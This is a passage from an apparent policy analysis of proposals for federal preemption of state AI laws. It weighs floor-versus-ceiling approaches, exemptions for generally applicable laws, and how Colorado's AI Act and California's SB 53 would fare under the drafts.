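Under the draft, states would lose the power to pass any law aimed at model development, but the federal duties offered in exchange would cover only large developers and catastrophic risks. California, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. If a court decided that this law targets development, the draft could suspend it without imposing any similar federal duty.

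Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wants a division of labor that sounds like the draft's. At the December panel that Keith covered, he said Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. But he opposed a three-year preemption clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His Utah bill would protect whistleblowers and make AI companies disclose their safety protocols and any incidents. A ban on state laws about model development would probably block much of that bill, so he has a reason to oppose preemption besides the length of the pause.

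Members of the same panel disagreed about whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling for state protections. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, said that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary conflict preemption would then resolve any real contradictions, displacing a state law only where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law obstructs the federal one. Blackburn has also favored a floor on at least some subjects. According to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), her unintroduced TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would let states enact stronger protections for children and consumers.

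Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted one standard for all fifty states. He gave a better example of conflict than supporters of preemption usually offer: some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do it. Conflict preemption under a federal floor might not solve this, because two state laws can contradict each other without either contradicting the federal one. Congress would have to write a rule on age verification. Londono (2026) makes the broader case for a ceiling in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Responding to Cantwell's proposed federal framework for frontier models, Londono argued that any such statute must be "unifying" and "preemptive".

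A ceiling makes federal enforcement more important, because states cannot make up for a weak regulator by passing stricter rules. Butler doubted that existing agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. Schruers said legislators should decide what an AI audit measures before requiring one, and suggested borrowing from international standards bodies. Fiefia worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Congress could ease some of these difficulties by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as it did for email.

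By December 2026 neither the White House framework nor the June draft had become law. Fiefia was then criticizing a proposed Frontier AI Act, and Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* lists a FRONTIER Act numbered H.R. 9925. The three-year clause that Fiefia criticized suggests that the bill grew out of the June draft, but this is unconfirmed. Any bill still pending when Congress ends its term in early January 2027 will lapse. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) describes members of the next Congress as eager for heavy regulation but notes that their bills must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

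### What counts as a generally applicable law

The exemption for generally applicable laws rests on the simple idea that fraud is illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit it, but it is much harder to write a statutory test for that idea than to state it.

If the test for preemption were whether a law mentions AI, a legislature could avoid it by changing a few words. Colorado, for example, could require every employer that scores job applicants, by any method, to assess whether the scores are biased. The law would not mention AI, but nearly all of its burden would fall on employers that use software. The test would also preempt harmless laws. Some states have passed statutes confirming that an old prohibition, such as the one on child sexual abuse material, covers images made with AI. Preempting these statutes would leave a state that clarified its law worse off than one that left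 it alone.

Congress could instead judge a law by its effects, as the Senate compromise did with its phrase "undue or disproportionate burden". That test would cover the rewritten Colorado law. It could also cover Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or scans of people's faces. The Illinois law long predates the current AI boom and applies to an employer's fingerprint time clock as well as to facial-recognition software. But a company that trains such software on millions of faces bears a far greater burden than an employer with a time clock, so whether a court finds the burden disproportionate depends on which businesses it compares.

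General laws are also at risk if Congress leaves the exemption out. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states could not use their ordinary consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, because the Airline Deregulation Act displaced any state law "relating to" airline rates. Three years later the Court allowed passengers to sue airlines for breach of contract. Congress had not said clearly which general laws it meant to preserve, so the courts had to decide. In the 2025 debate, supporters' descriptions of the moratorium similarly differed from its text. The R Street Institute explained the House version as covering laws that specifically target AI, but the operative words covered any law "regulating" it.

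A list of protected subjects would give courts more guidance. CAN-SPAM lists trespass, contract and tort law, and the White House framework lists fraud and the protection of children and consumers. But opponents can argue that anything missing from the list is unprotected. The governors' summary of the White House's exemptions does not mention civil rights law, although the best-known state AI law was about discrimination.

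### Colorado and California as test cases

That law was Colorado's original AI Act, which mainly concerned the use of AI in decisions about people. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, concerns the development of the most powerful models. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, requires all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. Both laws rely on civil enforcement by the state attorney general.

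The House moratorium would have blocked both laws for ten years because they regulate AI systems or models. The exemption for laws that promote AI would not have applied, since both laws place substantive requirements on AI companies that comparable technologies do not face. Nor would the exemption for criminal penalties. SB 53's date would not have mattered, because the moratorium also covered laws passed after it took effect. Colorado's older ban on hiring discrimination would have survived under Obernolte's broad reading of the exemptions, but the literal text left it unclear whether the ban could still be enforced when an employer used AI.

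Under the June draft, California probably could not enforce SB 53's main provisions for three years, because the law regulates model development directly. Federal duties on catastrophic risk would replace those provisions, and Californians would lose less if the duties closely matched SB 53's reporting rules and employee protections. Colorado's requirements for employers, lenders and others that use AI would probably survive, because they don't target development.

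The act's duties for developers are harder to classify. They apply to companies that build or substantially modify systems for high-risk uses, and the state could argue that a hiring system is distinct from the AI model inside it. If that argument failed, Colorado would lose those provisions and gain nothing comparable, because the federal duties concern catastrophe, not bias. The White House framework would produce a similar split. It would preempt SB 53 as a regulation of development, while the survival of Colorado's rules for users would depend on whether a court found them unduly burdensome. Westling has not specified a design, so how it would affect either law is unknown.

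Colorado's original act did not last long enough to test any of this. The Justice Department intervened against it, and a court blocked its enforcement before the postponed start date of June 30, 2026. When Jung wrote about the case that month, a replacement bill was expected to become law.
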